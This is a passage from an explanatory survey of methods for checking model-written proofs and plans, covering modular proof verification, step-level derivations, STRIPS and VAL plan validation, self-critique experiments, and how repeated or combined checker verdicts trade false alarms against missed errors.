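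Each module has premises, a conclusion and a short argument connecting them. The rewrite also records which modules use the conclusions of others, and which inherit assumptions from a larger module. After "let S be a vector space", for example, every lemma in that part of the proof can use S without defining it again.

The procedure, which the paper calls Block Verification, then runs as follows:

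1. A model rewrites the proof, with instructions not to repair it. Further calls compare the rewrite with the original and send back any module whose meaning has changed.
2. A separate call checks each module. It sees the module, the assumptions it inherits, and the statements of the earlier results it uses. It takes those results as true but has to confirm that their conditions hold.
3. A further call, the calibrator, decides which of the objections are real errors in the original proof.
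4. The whole process can run several times. A step then counts as faulty if any run flags it.

One of the proofs, for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, shows how this can help. An early result established that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first but not the second. The two statements were far apart in the full solution, but the call that checked the later lemma included both, and the checker detected the difference.

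The calibrator is needed because module checks produce many objections that don't matter. Some are about steps that any expert would fill in, and others are about mistakes that the rewrite introduced. The module checker therefore sorts its objections into serious gaps, acceptable omissions and easily repaired errors, and the calibrator compares them with the original proof. A user can also tell the calibrator how strict to be, because an author preparing a paper for publication may want to know about small slips that a reader would ignore.

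In the competition experiments, the calibrator filters the objections raised in the module checks, but it also sees the whole original solution, regrades every step, and can add errors that those checks missed. It is in effect a whole-proof grader that is also given a list of possible errors. The version for research papers can add errors too. Barkallah and colleagues used a narrower calibrator only for a small set of AI-written research proofs. It can't add errors, and it can dismiss an objection only by quoting the passage of the original that answers it.

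### What the context-length theorem proves

The paper includes a theorem about how much text each module check needs. Suppose a proof has n modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument of at most L characters, and a module inherits assumptions through at most D levels. Then a transformer of fixed size, the type of network behind language models, can carry out the module checks in a number of calls proportional to n, each with a context of at most

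c · L(L + D + 1),

where c is a constant that depends on the checking procedure. The bound comes from counting. A module inherits from at most D others, and it can use at most L earlier results, because naming each one takes at least one character. These modules and the module itself each add text in proportion to L. The number of modules n doesn't appear in the bound, whereas the input for a whole-proof check grows in proportion to n.

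The verdicts could still be wrong. The theorem shows that a fixed transformer can reproduce the verdicts of a given checking procedure, but a bad procedure would give bad verdicts even in a short context. Barkallah and colleagues expect shorter inputs to improve accuracy by reducing context rot, but they don't prove this.

The theorem also assumes a finished rewrite that meets its conditions. In practice, a model must read the entire proof to produce that rewrite. The faithfulness checks and the calibrator also read the original proof, so only one stage of the pipeline avoids long inputs. The bound is also loose. With L = 500 and D = 3, it allows 252,000 characters per call even with c = 1, which is longer than many complete proofs. On Hard2Verify, the measured average length of a module check did not grow with the length of the solution, which is more useful evidence than the bound.

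### Results on three sets of proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with whole-proof grading by the same model. They used Hard2Verify and built two sets of their own.

| Test set | Proofs | Known errors | What counts as finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 competition solutions | 780 steps | Flagging the incorrect step |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers | 109 | Naming the faulty result, or a place inside its proof |
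| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written research proofs | 24 | Giving the same reason as the expert referees |

On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the module method wrongly flagged 28% fewer sound steps per solution. When the researchers scored only the verdict on each complete solution, the module method caught more faulty solutions but was not consistently more precise.

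Each research paper contains a mistake that its authors later corrected, noting where it was. One author wrote that the proof of a lemma was incorrect and that the main result might not be true. Even after eight runs, each method missed roughly 40% of the known errors. The module method found more of these errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may be correct, since an author may have missed other mistakes or fixed them without saying so. A match is also weak evidence, because a checker gets credit for objecting to the right location even if its reason is bad.

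The third set does not have that weakness. It uses proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose problems from their own research to AI systems and referee the results. With GPT-5.5 and a single run, the module method found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, with 77% precision. Whole-proof grading found 54%, with 76% precision. More runs raised the module method's recall to 71% but barely changed that of whole-proof grading.

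This set contains only 24 errors, so the single-run gap amounts to about three of them. A language model also decided whether each objection matched a referee's, and when the researchers checked eight matches credited to their own method, they disagreed with two. The same model scored both methods, so its mistakes don't necessarily favor either, but they make a gap of three errors hard to rely on.

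In this experiment, both methods also began with a call that compared the theorem in the submission with the original problem. Checks on individual modules can't catch a mismatch between the two, because a proof can be correct in every step and still establish a weaker statement or add an assumption that isn't in the problem.

The module method is much more expensive than whole-proof grading. Eight runs over Hard2Verify cost $264 instead of $30, and eight runs over the research papers cost $772 instead of $76. Only about a third of the $264 was spent on the module checks, while about half was spent on rewriting the proofs and checking the rewrites.

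### Which part of the method helps

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline and tested what was left on Hard2Verify to find out where the improvement came from. Two variants skip the rewrite and check each original step in a separate call. The paper plots most results as precision-recall curves, so the comparisons below are mainly about which curve is better.

| Variant | What each checking call sees | Result |
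|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof grading | Whole solution, all steps judged together | Baseline |
| Full module method | One module, its premises and the results it uses | Better than the baseline |
| No faithfulness check | Same as the full method | Slightly worse than the full method |
| Rewrite, then one grading call | Whole rewrite and the original steps | Better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
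| No review by the calibrator | Same as the full method | Worse than the baseline |
| One original step per call, full context | Whole solution, one step judged | More precise, but with lower recall |
| One original step per call, in isolation | The problem and that step only | Worse than full context on both measures |

For isolated steps with four runs, the paper reports .730/.610, presumably precision and then recall. At those rates, the checker would find about 476 of the 780 incorrect steps and wrongly reject about 176 of the 1,080 correct ones. Checking steps with the full context gave better results on both measures at every number of runs.

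The labels explain some of that result. Hard2Verify counts inherited errors as incorrect steps, and a checker can't recognize an inherited error if it can't see the earlier one. Missing these errors lowers both recall and precision, because the checker makes fewer correct flags while its false alarms remain. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much worse the isolated checker was at judging what it could see. Counting only the first error in each solution would have separated poor judgment from missing context.

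The isolated step check described earlier includes the step's premises, but here the checker saw no earlier steps. It could not verify a step that says "substituting this into the previous equation," even if the step were correct. The results are evidence against checking steps without their premises, but no variant tested showing the checker an original step with only its premises.

Checking each step in a separate call didn't help much, even when the checker could see everything. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall that whole-proof grading reached in one call. Guo and colleagues, however, found a benefit from a similar arrangement. The results may differ because the whole-proof grader on Hard2Verify already has to give a verdict on every step, so it gets some of the benefit of splitting without the extra calls.

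The rewrite, by contrast, helped even when a single call graded the whole proof. Stating the premises and conclusions explicitly seems to make errors easier to see. Checking the modules separately helped further.

Without the calibrator, that gain disappeared and the result fell below the baseline. This variant matched the module checker's objections to the original steps without reviewing them. Inherited errors may again explain part of the drop, since a module check assumes that the results it uses are true. But the calibrator also rereads the solution, and no variant added a calibrator to the whole-proof grader. The cost comparison doesn't test that combination either. Extra runs of the whole-proof grader can only add flags, while a calibrator that reviewed its objections might remove false alarms. The experiments support the full pipeline over plain whole-proof grading, but they don't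 show that the modules are the best use of the extra money.

The faithfulness check improved results only slightly, and dropping it cut the cost by about a quarter. The check may matter more with longer proofs or less capable models. Translation into Lean carries the same risk, because a computer can confirm a formal proof of the wrong statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a safeguard in which one agent translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing any comments, and another agent compares the result with the original. This prevents a single agent from noticing a mismatch and ignoring it.

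### Making the checker fill in each step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, asks more of the checker. For every step, an agent has to write out a fuller derivation of the same conclusion by the same route. If it can't, the step stays open. The agent sorts whatever the derivation uses into statements from the proof itself (Γ), results from outside it (Σ) and routine background (T). A step with conclusion a is valid if

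Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ a, using only the routine rules in T,

where ⊢ means "implies". In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, one step concludes that a is even. Here Γ contains the facts that a is an integer and that a² is even, and Σ contains the theorem that an integer with an even square is even. The agent has to prove each item in Σ or cite a precise source for it, and explain why it applies.

The agent can mark a step as flawed only by naming a specific false statement or invalid inference, which it then reexamines. It accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and gives up after five rounds without progress. It may therefore reject a proof because it couldn't complete the argument, even if it found no error.

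Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof, 11 valid and 10 invalid. A method got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and pointed to a faulty step. All four methods used GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total right (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, direct prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
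| Whole proof, Codex agent | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, Codex agent | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Full derivation of each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Whole-proof grading caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. Sun's method caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 valid ones. The sentence-by-sentence version, which wrote a plain comment on each step without sorting the step's sources, judged the same total number of proofs correctly. Compared with that version, Sun's full derivations prevented one false acceptance but added one false alarm. That may be better for someone who must not rely on a false theorem, but it doesn't make the method more accurate overall.

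In both step-level versions, the same agent keeps files on all the steps, can return to earlier ones, and can search the literature, so the steps are not isolated. The study is therefore about dividing up the work and demanding more detail, and provides little evidence about hiding context.

All three simpler methods accepted one of the invalid proofs. The proof states a false general rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, and then applies the rule correctly. A checker that accepts the rule as a premise will find nothing wrong with the step that applies it. Sun's agent also had to justify the rule, and it could not do so.

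The agent didn't always have a good reason for rejecting the proof, though. Sun made a shorter version that isolated the error and ran the agent on it ten times. The agent rejected the proof nine times and found the right step, but instead of explaining the error, it objected that the step's claim contradicted other facts in the proof. Sun considers this objection unreasonable because the step belongs to a proof by contradiction, where contradictions are expected.

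### Assumptions that experts leave out

The three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify all rely on unstated conventions. One concerns a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists on this problem assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, and the agent refused to add the assumption.

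The other two concern a matrix described in the problem as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and the proofs invert the diagonal entries, which fails if one is zero. Experts know that the matrices used in this setting normally have positive diagonals, but the agent followed the definition and called the proofs flawed.

These count as false alarms under the answer key, but they could be useful to a reader, since someone outside the field would benefit from knowing that a proof needs linear groups. The mistake is to treat an unstated assumption as proof of an error. A checker could instead report the missing assumption so that an expert can judge whether it is standard, which is close to what Sun proposes for future systems.

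Sun also gave the agent the linearity assumption for the first proof and a sketch of the reference solution. The agent then verified the proof. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since the sketch may have helped more than the assumption.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Even if the ten invalid proofs had been chosen at random, catching all ten would be compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. But Sun chose proofs on which experts had reached a clear verdict, and included two flawed ones to make the set harder. Running a method three times on the same proofs measures its consistency but doesn't make the sample larger.

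The answers may also have leaked, because First Proof's problems and expert comments are public. Sun discarded any run whose logs showed that the agent had found them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt asking it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that the model's training included the published material. Another possibility is that a different model with a well-worded prompt doesn't need step-level checking on these proofs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and either would weaken the case for the more elaborate method.

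### Shortening the text instead of splitting it

Unlike a finished proof, a reasoning model's working contains false starts and repeated calculations. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shortens the working before checking it. One model condenses it into a list of the steps that lead to the answer. A second model reads the whole list and returns an explanation and the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if there is none. The second model still sees all the steps together, but there are fewer of them and they proceed without backtracking.

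Wu and colleagues trained the checker, a model with 32 billion parameters, on more than 40,000 solutions that experts had annotated. To make the most of the experts' time, they mainly chose solutions on which repeated checks by the current model disagreed. Part of the training used the reward

R = −1 if the checker is wrong about whether the solution contains an error,

R = λ^|predicted step − true step| otherwise,

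with λ between 0 and 1. The checker gets the full reward of 1 for the exact step and less the further away it is. A near miss therefore still earns something, which gives the model a signal to learn from on solutions where the exact location is hard to find.

On a test set of 2,200 solutions, the trained checker reached an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution was sound. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3, and the model the checker was trained from scored 75.5. When they also had to name the exact step, the scores were 74.7, 67.3 and 71.1 respectively. All the models read the same condensed solutions, so the results show the value of expert training but not of condensing. Measuring the effect of condensing would require running the same checker on the full working as well.

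Condensing can also create errors. Wu and colleagues ran their checker on 674,000 solutions from a public training set that had been filtered only by final answer, and it flagged 53,700. Experts examined 50 of these and agreed that 44 had a real problem, which suggests that at least 7% of the whole set has faulty reasoning. Two of the six false alarms came from summaries that left a gap in a correct argument. For this test the researchers used the summaries that came with the data, so a better summarizer might have avoided both.

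A summary could also repair a faulty argument and make it look sound. The 50 examined cases can't show how often this happens, because they include only solutions that the checker flagged.

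## Checking a structured plan

Each action in a plan changes the situation in which the next one takes place, so a fact that holds early in the plan may no longer hold later, whereas a lemma that holds on page 2 of a proof still holds on page 20. A checker therefore needs to test whether each action is possible in the state that the earlier actions leave, and whether the final state meets the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan executable if it passes the first test and valid if it passes both.

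### The STRIPS check

STRIPS, an early formalism for automated planning, reduces this to bookkeeping. A state is a list of the facts that are currently true. Each action a has three lists of its own: pre(a), the facts it requires; del(a), the facts it makes false; and add(a), the facts it makes true. A program starts with the initial state and goes through the plan in order:

1. Test whether every fact in pre(a) is in the current state s. If one is missing, the action is impossible and the plan fails.
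2. Otherwise, delete and add facts to get the next state, s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).
3. Repeat with the next action.
4. After the last action, test whether every goal fact is in the final state.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that PDDL, the successor to STRIPS, is the most widely adopted language for describing such problems, and that a program called VAL can check PDDL plans. VAL is a sound verifier because it accepts a plan only if the plan passes all of these tests.

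### A plan that fails at its fourth action

Blocksworld, a standard test problem, consists of blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Suppose that C sits on A, that A and B sit on the table, and that the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B. A model proposes four actions:

| Action | Required facts | Facts deleted | Facts added |
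|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off A | C on A, C clear, hand empty: all true | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Hand holds C, A clear |
| 2. Put C on B | Hand holds C, B clear: both true | Hand holds C, B clear | C on B, C clear, hand empty |
| 3. Lift A off the table | A on table, A clear, hand empty: all true | A on table, A clear, hand empty | Hand holds A |
| 4. Put A on B | Hand holds A: true. B clear: **false** | – | – |

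Action 4 is impossible because C is now on B. You can't tell this from the wording of the action alone, and the same action would have worked if action 2 had put C on the table.

A check that used only the apparent premises of action 4 would probably pass it. Those premises are that the hand is holding A, which action 3 achieved, and that B is clear, which was true at the start. Listing a step's premises is enough in an argument, where they stay true, but an action in a plan can make an earlier premise false. To know that the premises still hold, the checker needs either the current state or every earlier action.

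Now suppose action 4 puts A on C instead. Every action is possible, but the final tower has A on C and C on B, and the goal was A directly on B. No check of a single action can catch this, because the fault appears only when the checker compares the final state with the goal.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how often each failure occurs. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked the models' plans against hidden PDDL versions. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, while 2.5% to 9% were executable but missed the goal. The models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are old and don't reason at length before answering, so current models should fail less often. Still, a checker that tested only individual actions would have passed every executable plan that missed the goal.

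### GPT-4 as its own plan checker

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. A separate GPT-4 call judged each plan, given the rules and the problem. If the judge found a fault, the planner received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 with self-critique, and 88 when the plan validator VAL did the checking.

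GPT-4 had approved 38 (84%) of the 45 faulty plans left at the end of the self-critique loop, and had rejected only one of the 55 valid plans. False acceptance was the dominant error, but the loop exaggerates it. The loop retries rejected plans and stops at approved ones, so faulty plans that GPT-4 wrongly approves accumulate in the final results.

A later paper by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also tested GPT-4's verdicts outside the loop. On a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 passed only 18.6% of the faulty ones. If its verdicts were independent, a checker with that error rate would still pass at least one of 15 faulty plans in a row 95% of the time, so a loop that stops at the first approval can often end with a faulty plan.

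The paper covers three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it has to color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of the actions and facts with misleading words. The first three columns below show the percentage of 100 problems solved, with the sound verifier reporting the first error it found. The last two show GPT-4's error rates as a checker on the separate sets.

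| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

In graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique failed because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. When checking colorings, it invented connections between points and misreported their colors, and one invented conflict is enough to reject a correct coloring. In Mystery Blocksworld, it was often wrong about whether an action's preconditions held. The loop then discarded correct answers and ended with worse ones, reducing the share of colorings solved from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colorings correctly, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting all of them.

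On the Game of 24, GPT-4 had a higher rate of false alarms than of false acceptances, but it made more false acceptances in total because about three quarters of the expressions in the test set were wrong. Blocksworld was the only task where the false-acceptance rate was higher than the false-alarm rate, and the only one where self-critique helped.

Most of the benefit of a sound verifier came from its verdict rather than its criticism. When GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times until the verifier accepted an answer, it solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the colorings and 68% of the Blocksworld problems. However, GPT-4 solved 60% of the Blocksworld problems when told only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when also told where the first error was. These results don't fit Stechly and colleagues' report that the level of feedback made very little difference.

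### What newer models can do

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results by having a model write out the STRIPS check. For each action, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to look up the preconditions, test them, and write down the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with VAL's verdicts.

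They then removed parts of the critique prompt and tested the results on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The model's first plans were right about 56% of the time.

| Critique prompt | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules of the domain, written state after each action, instruction to verify every action | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the written states | 64.0% |
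| Also without the instruction to verify every action | 57.5% |

With the shortest prompt, self-critique gained almost nothing. The loop also used 3,400 calls instead of 6,100, because the model approved plans sooner. The model critiqued each plan in one call with the whole plan in view, so the benefit came from making it track the state, not from splitting the plan across calls or hiding parts of it. False acceptance was still the most common error, and false alarms were very rare.

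GPT-5 hardly needs this help on small problems. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models whether plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time and GPT-4o 80.37%. GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly rejections of valid plans. It rejected 32% of the valid plans, but 97% of the plans it accepted were valid. The most common kind of error therefore depends on the model and the prompt, even among models of similar age.

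Models have also become much better at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names, a change similar to the one that had defeated GPT-4.

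The old conclusion that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and VAL separated the valid plans from the faulty ones. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, so GPT-5's near-perfect score doesn't show that it could check a plan with hundreds of actions.

### Outside checkers for model-written plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes having a model write candidate plans and a group of outside critics check them. Hard critics test requirements with definite answers, such as preconditions, deadlines and budgets. VAL or a simulator can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics judge qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences, and these can be language models. A controller combines the critics' objections into the next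 prompt, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts the plan.

Language models in the design also translate plans into the formats that the critics read, and help an expert write down the rules of the domain. The expert does this once per domain, and the user clarifies the request once per problem. Neither the expert nor the user takes part in the loop, partly because people who keep prompting until a plan looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

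With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4-era models solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a delivery domain, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. The model still has to come up with a good plan before the critic can accept it. In travel planning, critics that checked budget limits and common-sense rules raised performance to about six times the baseline. The best earlier prompting method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved 0.7% of those tasks, so a sixfold improvement for that model would still be only around 4%.

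Outside checkers are useful even if models plan well, because a sound verifier gives a guarantee that even a model with 99% accuracy can't. But the guarantee covers only the rules in the verifier. If VAL's rules omit the lease's requirement for registered post, it will accept a plan that uses ordinary mail. Kambhampati and colleagues compare a critic's approval to the "no objection" certificates in NASA mission planning, where each reviewer clears a plan only from their own point of view.

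Someone also has to write the rules, and models often get them wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which most model-written PDDL was syntactically valid but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each plan and its goal for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can violate a formal requirement. This method gave no verdict on 6.87% of the plans and the correct verdict on 95.89% of the rest, so it was right on about 89% of all plans. On these small problems, GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged the plans directly, because translation added errors.

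Checkers written by current models tend to be too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that test whether an agent has completed a task. The programs by GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 19 in the main comparison, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. For one banking task, its program left a harmless lookup off the list of permitted tools and rejected all nine valid solutions. In the records they examined more closely, at least 88% of the rejections of valid solutions came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Running each program on one solution known to be correct would expose most of these errors.

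### Keeping track of the state in ordinary language

Few everyday plans come with a PDDL description, but a checker can keep the state as a written list. In Wu and Liu's *ProRAC* (2025), a separate model call handles each action. It receives the current state, the action and a plain-language description of the rules, then writes the new state. Another check tests whether the action's preconditions hold. This is like checking a reasoning step in isolation, with the current state in place of the premises.

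On a set of Blocksworld plans, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 88.9% to 100%. Most of the reported scores are consistent with a test of 45 questions, so the difference may be only five plans. Results on harder domains were mixed. In Depots, which combines trucks with stacks of crates, accuracy on questions about the complete state rose from 73.7% to 94.7% for GPT-4o but fell from 81.6% to 65.8% for GPT-4o-mini. An error in one state carries over into every later call, so a model that can't update the state reliably may do better when given the whole plan at once.

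Wu and Liu relate the models' mistakes to three old problems in artificial intelligence, and each has a counterpart in the lease plan:

- **The frame problem** is to work out what an action leaves unchanged. Writing a letter doesn't move the deadline.
- **The ramification problem** concerns indirect effects. If the tenant posts the notice late, the lease may continue and more rent may fall due.
- **The qualification problem** is that nobody can list every precondition. Posting a notice works only if the address is right, the landlord still lives there, and so on.

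Another option is for the model that divides up a task to write a check for each subtask in advance, as in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). These checks generally made fewer false acceptances than generic ones, which were flexible enough to pass most sound work but also let many errors through. Critiquing the whole plan can also help. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro critiqued plans by three other models, and one round of revision made the plans work better on two tool-use benchmarks.

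An agent that is already carrying out its plan can check the actual state instead of inferring it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their agents a way to do this, but the agents used it before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a critic hardly helped. An impossible action ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. The critic was a separate call to the same model, but it saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it had no new information to correct a wrong belief. Similarly, a tenant can check the postal tracking record instead of assuming that the letter arrived.

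### Checking the goal and finding what is missing

The lease plan's missing step is easier to see once the goal is a list of facts. "End the lease on 30 June" is too vague to test, so the checker must first extract the requirements from the lease, which are that the tenant gives notice by 1 May and sends it by registered post. It can then compare these with the state at the end of the plan. By then the tenant has posted a letter on 25 May by an unspecified method and returned the keys, so both requirements fail. The comparison reveals the omission, as well as the late notice, even if the check of step 3 missed the wrong deadline.

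*How2Everything* (2026), a study of how-to instructions, includes a similar legal example. An owner selling a share of an apartment must notify the co-owners, keep proof of delivery, wait for the response period to end, and only then transfer the share. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 kept this order, but another answer went straight to the transfer without checking that the response period had ended.

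The checker should list the requirements before it reads the plan, because a list based on the plan will probably have the same gaps. Even then, the checker can miss omissions, as in Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes. The companion paper, *One note in three* (2026), reports that the more sensitive of the study's two methods caught 58.9% of the omissions rated critical and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The other method wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes and caught 24.6% of those with an omission, naming the missing fact each time. A lease may be easier because it states its requirements outright. But a plan may lack only a single step, and *AbsenceBench* found that models have more trouble detecting missing text when less of it is missing.

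Sometimes no plan can reach the goal. If the tenant first asks for help on 10 May, it is already too late to give the landlord 60 days' notice before 30 June. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks, and their models identified them as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Unless the checker also tests whether the goal is still possible, the loop will keep rejecting plans and requesting new ones, and the tenant will never be told to choose a later date.

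## Repeated checks, different models and combined verdicts

A checker that goes through a plan step by step returns many verdicts, which a program or a person has to combine into one decision. The simplest rule, which Ling and colleagues use in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, rejects the plan if the checker flags any step. Under this rule, a small error rate on single steps becomes a large one for the whole plan. Repeating the checks or adding a second model can help, but only if the checks don't all make the same mistakes.

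### How errors add up over 20 steps

Take a plan with 20 steps and a checker that flags 5% of sound steps and 80% of faulty ones. GPT-5 came close to these rates on the competition proofs in Hard2Verify. Assume for now that the verdicts are independent. A sound plan passes only if the checker passes all 20 steps, and the chance of that is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The checker accepts about 95% of sound steps but rejects 64% of sound plans. To pass 90% of sound plans, it could reject no more than about 0.5% of sound steps.

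Now suppose one of the 20 steps is faulty. The plan passes only if the checker misses that step and passes the other 19:

0.20 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.075.

The checker therefore rejects the plan about 92% of the time. This is higher than the 80% rate for a faulty step because false alarms on sound steps also cause rejections. In about 12% of cases, the checker misses the real fault and rejects the plan only because of a false alarm. A tenant in that position would rewrite a sound step and still miss the deadline. A high rejection rate for faulty plans is thus weak evidence that the checker finds the faults.

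The 36% figure may be too low in practice because false alarms can cluster. A checker that wrongly rejects one way of counting days will flag it every time a plan uses it. If the average rate stays at 5% but the false alarms are concentrated in a few plans, more plans will pass without any.

Flagging a step only if two checks both fail it can reduce false alarms. If the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate per step falls to 0.05² = 0.25% and the detection rate falls to 0.80² = 64%. A sound plan then passes 95% of the time, and the checker rejects a plan with one faulty step 66% of the time. If the second check always repeats the first check's verdict, these figures stay at their single-check values of 36% and 92%. If it repeats that verdict half the time and is independent otherwise, they are 59% and 83%.

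The table compares four rules, assuming the checks are independent. The last column leaves out calls that can't change the verdict on a step. For example, confirming flags takes a second call only for flagged steps, and a sound plan has one flagged step on average.

| Flag a step if | Sound plan passes | Plan with one fault rejected | Average calls for a sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 36% | 92% | 20 |
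| Either of two checks objects | 13% | 99% | 39 |
| At least two of three checks object | 86% | 91% | 42 |
| Both of two checks object | 95% | 66% | 21 |

Taking the majority verdict of three checks looks best here, since it rejects almost as many faulty plans as a single check and far fewer sound ones. But this depends on the checks being independent and on each one catching a faulty step more than half the time.

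The choice between a single check and confirmed flags depends on how much each mistake costs and how common faulty plans are. Confirmation lets through an extra 27% of faulty plans and saves 59% of sound ones from rejection. If a share p of plans has one fault, the single check is the better rule when

(cost of a missed fault) / (cost of a needless rejection) > 2.2 × (1 − p)/p.

Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if a missed fault is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a needless rejection when half the plans are faulty, or about 20 times as harmful when one in ten is. Rechecking a date takes a minute and a late notice can mean paying more rent, so the tenant should look into every flag.

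### Asking the same model again

Ling and colleagues tested majority voting on AddSub, a set of school addition and subtraction problems. GPT-3.5 judged each step up to ten times, and they used the majority verdict. With ten votes instead of one, it passed 92% of sound solutions, up from 86%, but caught only 40% of faulty ones, up from 38%. If this test used the same 50 sound and 50 faulty solutions as the main test, ten votes passed three more sound solutions and caught one more faulty one.

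The false alarms were thus partly random, but the misses mostly weren't. If each vote had an independent 38% chance of catching an error, a majority vote of nine would catch only about 23% of errors, because voting strengthens whichever verdict is more likely. The detection rate stayed flat instead, which suggests that GPT-3.5 caught some errors almost every time and rarely caught the others.

Stronger models seem to have more errors that they catch on some attempts and miss on others. In that case, rejecting an answer if any check flags an error works better than majority voting. If one check has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority of three catches it 22% of the time, while at least one of the three notices it 66% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules on 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level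 problems. Adding more checks barely changed the results under majority voting, but kept improving them when one flagged error was enough to reject a proof.

The best version starts with a check of the whole proof. If that finds no error, further calls focus on each half, then on each quarter, stopping as soon as one finds an error. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, GPT-5-mini passed 92% of the sound proofs and caught about 66% of the faulty ones with a single check. With up to seven checks per proof, it passed 85% and caught 82%. The extra checks therefore improved the results overall, provided that rejecting a sound proof is as bad as passing a faulty one.

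Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues read through a number of them for four models and sorted them by hand:

| Checker | Real, critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

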